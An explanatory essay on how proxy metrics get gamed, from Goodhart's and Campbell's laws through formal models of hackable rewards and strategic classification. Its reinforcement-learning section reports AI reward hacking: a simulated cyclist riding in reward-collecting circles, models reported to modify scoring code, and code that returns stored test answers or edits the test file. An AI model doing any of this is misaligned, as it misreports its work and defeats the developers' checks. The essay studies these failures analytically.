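# Gaming of Proxy Metrics: How Exploits Are Discovered, Spread and Closed

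## Scores, proxies and gaming

Gaming a proxy metric means improving a number without improving the valuable thing it stands in for. Schools have done it with test results, police departments with crime statistics and web publishers with search rankings. AI models do it with their training rewards. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all described the pattern, usually under different names.

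Suppose a search engine company wants the most useful pages at the top of its results. Its software cannot observe usefulness, so the company counts the links to each page, assuming that people mostly link to pages they found worth reading. The company is the scorer because it sets the scoring rule and applies it. Each page, together with its publisher, is a scored party. Usefulness is the goal, and the link count is the proxy, the measurable quantity that the scorer uses in place of the goal. A scored system is any arrangement like this, in which a number or a rank decides who gets a reward (in this case, visitors).

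On launch day the link count may work rather well, because people made the existing links without thinking about rankings, and the count reflects what they liked. Then publishers notice that links bring visitors. One shopkeeper sets up two hundred empty websites and points them all at the shop's page, which rises in the rankings without becoming more useful. This is gaming, whether or not the company had a rule against it. The ring of empty sites is an exploit, meaning a specific, repeatable way of gaming a specific proxy. Real search engines have been through many rounds of this. The company counted the shopkeeper's links correctly, but the count had been informative only because of people's reasons for linking, and the ranking gave them a new reason.

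### Three statements of the problem

The best-known statement of the problem came out of monetary policy. When Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, economists disagreed about whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold, could be predicted from interest rates and the country's total income in cash terms. The Bank asked Goodhart to find out. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls finding quite a stable relationship in the British data for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge. It also used the finding to argue against the direct credit controls that had constrained the main banks more or less continuously since 1939, because if the relationship held, the Bank could rely on interest rates instead.

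The controls were removed in 1971. Over the next two years £M3 grew far faster than the equation predicted from incomes and interest rates. Goodhart attributes much of this to the banks, which were now free to compete and offered much better rates on deposits. At one point some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight away, which increased £M3 without any extra spending. Critics blamed lax policy instead. But the equation for M1, which the Bank had not chosen, kept working. Goodhart also noticed that between 1972 and 1974 equations of this kind became unreliable in most developed countries, and that the worst breakdown was almost always in whichever measure the central bank preferred.

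Goodhart quipped at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In a reference entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the line as a throwaway based on limited empirical observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's worked-out argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships observed under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

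The evidence was thin, and an oil shock and a property boom happened in the same few years. Central banks had also tended to choose the measure with the best record so far, and the best performer will usually do somewhat worse afterwards through luck alone. But luck would only explain a fall back towards the average, not why the chosen measure so often did worst.

The banks in this story were after market share, and the money figures moved as a side effect. No one paid them to raise £M3, so nobody was gaming anything. Gaming is only one way a relationship can break down under pressure, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later sorted those ways into distinct types. Goodhart has since addressed gaming directly in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which applies the 1975 wording to people who alter the data a prediction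 model uses, as a borrower might to get a better credit score. In the paper's mathematical model, people put the most effort into altering whatever the formula weights most heavily, other things being equal. A statistician who knows what the alterations cost can correct for them, but people then keep bearing the cost of manipulation that no longer gains them anything.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, proposed two "pessimistic laws" in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the likelier it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was Chicago, where vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the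 vote counts and widely trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always affected jobs, money and power, which gave people a reason to tamper with them, while the census had hardly mattered to anyone until recently.

Goodhart's remark does not cover the damage to the social process that Campbell described. When the £M3 equation failed, the Bank lost a forecasting tool. In Campbell's police example, both the statistic and sentencing were distorted. Superiors judged police departments by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to more old burglaries, since each confession closed a case. Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell draws on here, believed that many of these confessions were false. Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

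The best-known wording came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities. Its author, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, reworked a sentence by Keith Hoskin into "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version is broader than Goodhart's. It covers any measure, whereas his covered a statistical relationship between two things, and it omits his hedge "tend to".

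Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that much of Goodhart's original point was lost when his law was reworded. Goodhart was describing a central bank that targeted one quantity in the hope of moving another. A thermostat targets the same room temperature it measures, and this doesn't make temperature a worse measure. The number of smallpox infections is a very good measure of whether a campaign against smallpox is succeeding. Davies concludes that a target should be the thing one cares about, even if something related is much easier to measure.

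The thermostat is a fair counterexample to Strathern's sentence. The smallpox case seems less safe. A room has nothing to gain from a false reading, but a district health officer whose budget depends on low case numbers does, and some of Campbell's police departments improved their figures by not writing complaints down. Aiming at the goal itself helps only as far as the scorer can see the goal. (Davies grants that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart had in mind.)

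Writers on the subject disagree mildly about whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that the two noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. Goodhart's best-known text is the earlier one, since he spoke in Sydney in 1975 and Campbell's paper appeared in December 1976. But Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, though it is unclear from the printed text whether that version already contained the laws. Jeffery Rodamar has traced formulations of Campbell's idea back to 1969. The observation is older than both men's versions, since Campbell himself cites studies from the 1950s on what production targets did to Soviet factories.

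### Four responses to a score

A scored party can respond to a score by improving, which raises both the proxy and the goal. A publisher facing the link-counting search engine might write a better guide, for example. The party can also shift effort from what the score leaves out to what it measures, as when the publisher drops careful reference pages that few people link to and writes more of whatever attracts links. It can game the score within the rules, perhaps by swapping links with fifty other sites. Or it can falsify the record, perhaps by breaking into strangers' websites and planting links there, so that the owners appear to recommend a page they have never seen.

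Campbell's paper gives many examples of gaming. In one employment office, managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, and the staff held quick interviews that did little good. Rating staff by the number of people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the easiest cases and neglect those who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming". The placements were real, so this was a shift of effort rather than falsification. Soviet nail factories with a target in tons made their largest nails, and factories with a target in items made their smallest. The factories weighed and counted the nails correctly, but nobody needed so many of them. Campbell also describes falsification. In his reading of the research, the main effect of President Nixon's much-publicised crackdown on crime was to corrupt crime statistics, as police under-recorded crimes and moved others into less serious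 categories.

These distinctions are hard to maintain in practice. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, they replied that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test, which they had delivered. Most people thought this scandalous, but when Campbell wrote, people still debated whether a contractor could properly coach pupils on similar items from other tests. There is no natural line between teaching fractions, teaching the kind of fraction question common on the test, and teaching a specific question from it.

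Scorers and the people they score can disagree in good faith about what the goal was, because scorers seldom write it down in full. If they could, they would need the proxy less. Many tricks also do some good. A coached pupil probably learns a little mathematics, so the dispute is about how much of the gain is real. Rules also change. Swapping links is allowed until the search company bans it, and is a violation from then on. People also disagree about whom to blame. Where others complain of "teaching to the test", Davies would call the fault "not testing for the outcomes you want", which blames the scorer.

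Gaming can be defined by its result, as a rise in the proxy without a matching gain in the goal, regardless of what anyone intended or what the rules allowed. Applying this definition requires finding out what happened to the goal. The usual way is to use a held-out measure, which is a second measure of the same goal that carries no reward and so gives little reason for gaming. An example is a different mathematics test that doesn't affect anyone's pay.

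### The life of an exploit

An exploit begins with a gap, a way to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. In colonial Hanoi, as the University of Bonn (2023) recounts, the French government paid residents for each rat tail they handed in, but residents could take a tail without killing the rat. Discovery occurs when somebody finds the gap and uses it. Spread follows as others copy the exploit or find it themselves; in Hanoi, some people even farmed rats. Detection occurs when the scorer or an outsider notices the exploit. In Hanoi, tailless rats running about the city were a sign of it. The scorer may then apply a patch, a change to the rule, the measurement or its enforcement that is meant to stop the exploit. The last stage is displacement, when scored parties move to another exploit because the old one no longer works. A patch can itself open the next gap. According to Campbell, estimates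 of enemy casualties early in the Vietnam War were unverifiable and unbelievably large, so the American military switched to counting only the bodies left on the battlefield. Officers then began to judge battalions by the count, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Real cases can skip stages or go through them in a different order, and many exploits are never patched.

### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

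AI developers build scored systems too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and a program, a person or another model gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times, and no step in it checks why an attempt scored well. The developer is the scorer, the model is the scored party and the reward is the proxy.

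In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. It collected reward on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

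This is reward hacking, in which an AI model games the reward or test that developers use to train or judge it. The contractors in Texarkana presumably knew what the schools were hoping for, but the cycling program had only the reward and no information about the goal behind it. It would therefore be odd to call its behaviour cheating. Training can produce an exploit without such knowledge if the exploit turns up among the attempts and scores well. Recent language models can have more of this knowledge, because they can read a description of the task and reason about how the scoring works. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that some models had modified the scoring code instead of doing the task.

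For chatbots, the proxy often has two layers. Developers collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. The chatbot's score is then a prediction of human approval, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the answer. An answer can score well because it is long or because it agrees with a user who is wrong.

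The four responses carry over fairly well to AI models. A model rewarded for the number of automatic tests its code passes may learn to write code that works. It may instead write code that passes the tests but neglects security, which they don't check. It may write code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored copies of the expected answers, or it may edit the test file so that everything passes. Most programmers would call editing the test file falsification. Returning stored answers is closer to what the Texarkana contractors did, and a developer who never wrote a rule against it will have some of the same trouble saying which rule the model broke.

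## Why a proxy can be exploited

The nail factories, the Texarkana contractors and the cycling program could all raise a number without advancing the goal behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the relationship between a proxy and a goal can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only adversarial failure requires someone whose goal differs from the scorer's.

### The four variants

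Regressional failure comes from ordinary error. If a score reflects the goal plus some noise, choosing the highest scores also favours candidates whose noise happened to raise their score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact measure.

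In extremal failure, strong selection on a proxy leads to extreme cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. A formula that predicts damage from wind gauge readings could work for years and then fail in a hurricane, because the gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Sometimes the formula was too simple from the start, as when a straight line fits only a short stretch of a curve.

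Causal failure occurs when acting on a proxy breaks its link to the goal. A company that places windmills using a map of wind speeds will slow the wind if it builds enough of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an equivalent for chatbots. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a model trained to predict quality may learn to reward length. Training a chatbot to score well on that model then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

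In adversarial failure, another party with its own aims exploits the scorer's choice of proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that capable AI models might weaken the evaluation itself by producing work that is harder to assess.

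The variants often occur together. The shopkeeper's motive for building a ring of empty websites is adversarial, but the mechanism is causal, because the ring produces links without the reader's approval that links used to indicate. Regressional failure can happen without any gaming, as when a candidate gets a high score by luck. It still matters here because anyone who can make many attempts and submit the best one can deliberately use luck to raise their score.

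### Selection and error

Suppose an employer scores job applicants with a test. Ability is the goal, *V*, and the test adds an error, *X*, so the score is *U* = *V* + *X*. Ability and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An applicant who scores 2 has an expected ability of 1, because ability and error have the same distribution and so each accounts for half the score on average. For other variances, the expected ability at a score of *u* is *u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*)). If the error variance were 3, an applicant who scored 2 would have an expected ability of only 0.5.

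This is disappointing but not dangerous, because a score of 4 still indicates an ability of 2, and raising the required score still leads to better hires. An employer who knows the formula can halve each score to get an accurate expectation of ability.

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares normal error with heavy-tailed error of the same variance (a rescaled Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom). Ability is normally distributed in both cases.

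| Score | Expected goal with normal error | Expected goal with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

If the error is normally distributed, a total of 10 most plausibly comes from an ability and an error of about 5 each, because a single value of 10 would be far rarer than two values of 5. If the error is heavy-tailed, a single error of about 10 is a much more likely explanation. In that case, the score of the applicant hired with 20 points mostly reflects error in the test.

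Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They assume that the error is independent of the goal and belongs to a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, and that the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these assumptions, as the scorer raises the cut-off, the expected goal among those who pass falls back to the population average. "Catastrophic" here means that selection ends up no better or worse than picking at random. They also proved that when the error is independent and has a sufficiently light tail, the expected goal rises without limit, provided the goal itself has no upper bound. The outcome depends on how heavy the two tails are relative to each other. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail.

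Selection can also backfire without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers an AI model that writes *n* answers to a problem and a scoring program that picks one. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With only a few answers, the program usually picks a correct one. As *n* grows, the top-scoring wrong answer tends to catch up with the top-scoring correct one, because extremes depend mainly on spread. For normal distributions, this happens at roughly *n* = exp(*d*² / 2*s*²), where *d* is the gap between the averages and *s* the gap between the standard deviations. If *d* is 1 and *s* is 0.3, this is about 260 answers. Generating more answers exposes more of the scoring program's mistakes, even though nobody is trying to deceive it.

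Chatbot developers have a standard defence against errors in the reward. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour, using a measure of difference between probability distributions called KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed error can defeat this defence. A model can behave almost exactly as before and, on rare occasions, give an answer with an enormous score. An answer worth 1,000 points adds 10 to the average reward if the model gives it once in a hundred attempts. The penalty stays small because, under a heavy tail, the original model was already producing such answers now and then. (Keeping the best of *n* answers avoids the severe form of this problem for one family of heavy-tailed rewards, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026).)

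Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models for heavy-tailed errors. When one of them scored 16,000 texts from a chatbot, the scores looked roughly normal, and a direct search for high-scoring text found only small gains. Scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but light tails guarantee good results only if the error is also independent of the goal, and the same researchers think that in practice it isn't. In one of their examples, only mediocre candidates, those with goal values between −1 and 1, have any error. Very high scores then belong almost entirely to mediocre candidates with large positive errors, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

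### Features the proxy omits

A proxy can also measure some things perfectly and leave others out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose instructions mention only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The robot raises its proxy step by step, as far as resources allow, and the proxy is its only connection to what the person wants.

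Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The recommender first uses up the spare resources, which doesn't require lowering any attribute. It then trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement. If it takes equally from both, the total peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy doesn't show that the total has peaked, so the recommender continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then about 14, lower than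 at the start.

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, optimising any proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes overall value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example above, the floor at zero limits the damage. The theorem is therefore a better reason to ask how bad an omitted attribute could get than to expect every incomplete proxy to end in disaster. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had already analysed the same pattern in human work, where some of an employee's duties are measured and others are not.

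One remedy in the paper is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This requires the designer to list all the omitted attributes, and a designer who could do that would have little reason to omit them. The alternative is to keep updating the proxy. At each stage the person rewards whichever attributes currently bring the most value for the resources they use, then changes the proxy or switches the robot off before this stops being true. Improvement is guaranteed if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person can react. If the robot might be wasteful, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. A scorer who revises a formula every year relies on much the same condition about speed, since the revisions help only if scored parties adapt more slowly than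 the formula changes.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues ask whether any proxy can rule out this kind of loss. They work with policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy but lowers the expected goal, and unhackable if no such switch exists.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms and cleans them. No choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If only the attic earns a point, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms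 but is worth half as much to the owner.

Even the good proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, can be exploited when the robot's behavior can be random. A robot that cleans only the attic has an expected score of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has an expected score of 0.9 and is worth 1.9 on average. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy score but nearly halves the value to the owner.

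The main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is an average, so it changes in proportion to small changes in how often the robot takes each action. Unless the two reward functions weigh these changes in the same way, some small adjustment will raise one and lower the other.

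Only some restrictions on the set of policies help. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction. A finite list does help. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any goal and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the goal. The robot that must choose a fixed set of rooms has a list of eight policies, and a customer-service program that can only choose among approved replies is in a similar position. The designer still has to find the right proxy, and a natural choice can easily fail, as the attic-only reward does.

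The researchers acknowledge that the definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy disagrees with the goal only on policies that no training process would ever reach. It also makes no distinction between a proxy score that rises while the true goal suffers and one that falls while the true goal improves. A dishwashing robot could in principle score badly on dishes while solving climate change, and this possibility would make its reward hackable even though the outcome would be no cause for concern. A hackable proxy makes a loss possible, but the loss may be unlikely or small.

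### Why the goal rises and then falls

Optimising a proxy often improves the true objective for a while before making it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. The sides exist because a frequency can't be less than zero. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns.

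For example, suppose a walker on a flat field should get as far north as possible, but the proxy rewards distance in a direction 60 degrees east of north. At first the walker follows the proxy exactly and gains half a metre north for every metre walked. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. Each metre walked south-east along the fence still raises the proxy by about 0.26, but takes the walker 0.71 metres south. Raising the proxy now reduces northward progress, although the angle between the proxy and the goal never changed.

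If the proxy pointed only 30 degrees east of north, the same walker would slide north-west and keep gaining. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a real training run can meet many such boundaries, each of which changes the direction of travel. Later boundaries tend to be more dangerous, because each unit of change in behaviour produces less and less progress on the proxy.

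To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments (grids, cliffs, trees and random networks) and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They used one function as the goal and the other to create a series of proxies at varying distances from the goal. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results, performance on the goal rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy became stronger. The falls tended to be larger when the angle between proxy and goal was larger. The percentage depends heavily on the mix of environments and rewards that the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how often proxies designed by people fail. The results do show that the pattern can occur without a clever agent or a badly written reward.

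They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The developer estimates the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the goal, then stops training when the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below the size of the reward times the sine of that angle. For the walker at 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87. The walker gains 1 per metre in the open field and 0.26 along the fence, so the rule stops the walk at the fence, just before the goal would fall.

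In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the goal reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule guards against every goal within the estimated angle, and most of those goals would have gained from further optimisation. For the walker at 30 degrees, for example, the threshold is 0.5, so the rule again stops the walk at the fence, even though continuing would have taken the walker further north. The rule also offers no guarantee if the developer underestimates the angle.

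In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2019) applies a similar picture to human institutions such as science and markets. In his model, if the angle between proxy and goal is below 90 degrees, even practices aimed entirely at the proxy advance the goal somewhat. The field suggests that this holds while people can move freely in the proxy's direction, but can fail once they have used up the honest ways of scoring higher.

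### Cut-offs and self-reported inputs

A cut-off threshold makes a proxy easier to exploit. If a school admits everyone with 60 points or more, two extra points win a place for an applicant on 58 but make no difference to an applicant on 75. The incentive to game the score is strongest just below the cut-off, where a small exploit is enough, as it was for some households under Colombia's poverty score. Publishing the cut-off also lets applicants work out how many points they need. If a benefit shrinks gradually as the score changes, no one gains as much from a couple of points, although more people have a small reason to exaggerate.

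The other fault is relying on information that the scored party reports about itself. A family that understates its income on a form changes its score without changing its income. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who alters pupils' grades, which teaches the pupils nothing. The same weakness appears when an AI model's reward depends on its own statement that it has finished a task. The main deterrents to gaming here are the risk of detection and any reluctance to lie. When the score also has a known cut-off, the party can choose exactly how much to misreport.

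### When a proxy is safe enough

Almost no useful proxy is safe by Skalse and colleagues' definition, yet scorers rely on imperfect proxies every day and often do better than they would without them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more practical definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, that compares the result with an alternative. A proxy that correlates with the goal under some reference policy, such as current practice, is hackable only if optimising it fully serves the goal less well than the reference policy does. A search company could apply this by checking whether its ranking, once publishers have gamed it as much as they can, still serves readers better than last year's.

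Whether a proxy is good enough depends on how strongly it is optimised. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a little information about the goal can yield a proxy that improves on the present, provided the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough. In the same model, a sufficiently capable optimiser brings catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. So a test that works well for choosing among thirty job applicants may be a poor reward for a model that can try a million answers.

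A proxy is safe enough if, even under the strongest optimisation pressure it will face, using it serves the goal better than the realistic alternative would. This is more likely when scored parties cannot supply or alter the inputs, when they have few attempts, and when nothing the proxy omits can get much worse. Scorers can rarely verify all of this in advance, and the pressure usually grows once people learn what the score is worth. Scorers can keep checking with a held-out measure. If the proxy keeps rising while the held-out measure stalls, they should stop optimising or change the proxy.

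## How people respond to being scored

Employees, exam candidates and hospital managers usually know what a higher score is worth to them and roughly what it would take to get one. Economists and computer scientists have modeled how people weigh the two, to work out when scoring improves people's work and when it mainly wastes effort or makes the score less informative.

### Measured and unmeasured work

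Many employers pay a fixed wage even where they could measure output and pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Earlier theory held that a bonus motivates people but also exposes them to bad luck, so employers had to balance effort against risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that most jobs involve several tasks, and that a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. Their leading example is a school that pays teachers by test results.

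A hypothetical teacher prepares lessons in basic skills, which the test covers, and in writing and discussion, which it doesn't. With no bonus, the teacher spends four hours a week on each out of interest in the job. The school then pays a bonus for each hour's worth of tested progress. Time spent on one kind of lesson leaves the teacher more tired for the other, so a bonus for basic skills also reduces work on writing and discussion. If each extra pound in the bonus rate adds 80 minutes a week to the first and removes 40 minutes from the second, then at £3 the teacher spends eight hours on basic skills and two on writing and discussion. At £6, the teacher spends twelve hours on basic skills and none on writing and discussion.

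For every extra hour of tested teaching, the school therefore loses half an hour of untested teaching. If the test is accurate, the best bonus equals the value of an hour of tested teaching minus half the value of an hour of untested teaching. If an hour of tested teaching is worth £10 to the school and an hour of untested teaching is worth £16, the best bonus is £2. If the untested hour is worth £20 instead, the best bonus is zero, even though tested teaching is valuable and the school can measure it perfectly.

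The general formula for the best bonus, α, is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more measured work and a little more unmeasured work. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiresome as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much work on one task makes the other more tiresome. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy (*σ*²) and the worker dislikes risk (*r*). If *C*₁₂ is negative, each task makes the other easier, and the best bonus goes up. So the case against paying teachers by test results is much weaker for a teacher whose work on basic skills also makes the discussions easier to run.

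If an hour of work is equally tiring whatever the task, even a small bonus for the measured task leads the worker to spend every hour on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation, where the owner can check whether the builder finished on time but not how much care the builder took. If a careless job is worth nothing to the owner, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This assumes the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee and divide it as the owner asks. Removing the bonus would not produce any care from a builder who works only for bonuses.

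Pay in fast-food chains fits the model. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that franchisees also own the restaurant's long-run value, so a strong reward for this month's sales doesn't tempt them to run the restaurant down. For employees, they suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offering strong incentives only in the first.

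### Paying to pass

The teacher with a bonus at least teaches more basic skills, but people can also raise their score without changing anything the scorer wants. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) mentions research linking pupils' success to the number of books in their parents' home. If a school used this number in admissions, it would soon be admitting children whose parents had bought books and left them unread.

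Scoring can be modeled as a game with two moves. The scorer first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then sees the rule and can change their features at a cost, which they do only if acceptance is worth more to them than that cost. The scorer wants to classify people by their original features.

Suppose a college wants to admit every candidate who would score at least 70 without gaming, and there is one candidate at each whole mark. Passing is worth 100 to each of them, and each extra mark costs 10 in coaching that teaches nothing. If the college sets the pass mark at 70, the candidate on 61 spends 90 to gain nine marks and passes. The candidate on 60 would have to spend 100 and only break even, and in the model people who would only break even don't buy coaching. So everyone from 61 to 69 games the exam, and the college admits nine people it didn't want.

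A college that expects this can raise the pass mark to 79. The candidate on 69 now needs ten marks and gives up, while the candidate on 70 buys nine and gets in. A pass mark of 80 would shut out the candidate on 70. The right candidates get in again, but those on 70 to 78 have to buy marks that they wouldn't need if nobody gamed. They spend 450 in total, the same as the nine unqualified candidates spent under the old pass mark, so the waste is just as large, but the people who deserved to pass now pay for it.

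Smitha Milli and colleagues studied this cost in 2019. They defined the social burden of a rule as what qualified people must spend to be accepted, and found that it tends to rise when a scorer makes its rule more accurate against gaming. The burden also falls unevenly. If a mark costs one candidate 20 because the nearest tutor is two hours away, that candidate will buy at most four marks, and needs an honest score of 75 to reach 79. A candidate who pays only 5 a mark can reach 79 from 60. When both kinds of candidate sit the exam, no single pass mark selects the right people.

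Hardt and colleagues took a first step towards rules designed to withstand gaming. They found fast methods for computing a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of gaming costs. These methods require the scorer to know, at least approximately, what gaming costs. They also proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every large case.

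### Differences in the ability to game

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more than that. An observer sees only what a person does and can't tell how much of it comes from each trait.

Gaming harms a ranking mainly because some candidates gain more from it than others, and higher stakes widen those differences. If every candidate gained fifteen marks, the order would stay the same, and a college that knew about the fifteen marks could subtract them.

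As the reward for each point rises, gaming can quickly come to account for most of the differences in scores. Suppose natural scores, the ones people would get without gaming, have a standard deviation of 10. Gaming adds points in proportion to the reward per point, and the number added per unit of reward varies between people with a standard deviation of 2, independently of their natural scores. When the reward per point is 1, gaming adds a variance of 4 to the natural variance of 100, so 96 per cent of the variance in scores is natural. The natural share falls to 50 per cent when the reward is 5 and to 20 per cent when it is 10. At a reward of 10, someone who scores ten points above average has an expected natural lead of only two.

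Frankel and Kartik find that as stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. This is a loss for most scorers, though an employer who wants people who prepare hard for tests might not mind. They also find that showing the same behaviour to additional observers can worsen the existing observers' information. For example, a credit score could be quite informative while only banks use it, but less so once landlords and employers also ask for it, because people then have more reason to work on the score.

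A measure may have a good record from a time when little depended on it, as Campbell argued about the American census. This complicates the usual advice to reserve the best measures for the most important decisions.

### Refitting the rule

A scorer can wait for people to respond to a rule and then refit it to the new data, instead of predicting their response. Researchers call the general problem, in which a prediction rule changes the behaviour it is meant to predict, performative prediction. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as one case of it.

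The college might begin with a pass mark of 70 and check each year how many of the students who scored exactly the pass mark turned out to be unqualified. If at least half were, it raises the mark by one. In the first year, ten students score exactly 70, and nine of them are unqualified students who bought extra marks. At a pass mark of 71, eight of the ten are unqualified, and at 74, five are. At 75 only four are, so the college stops raising the mark.

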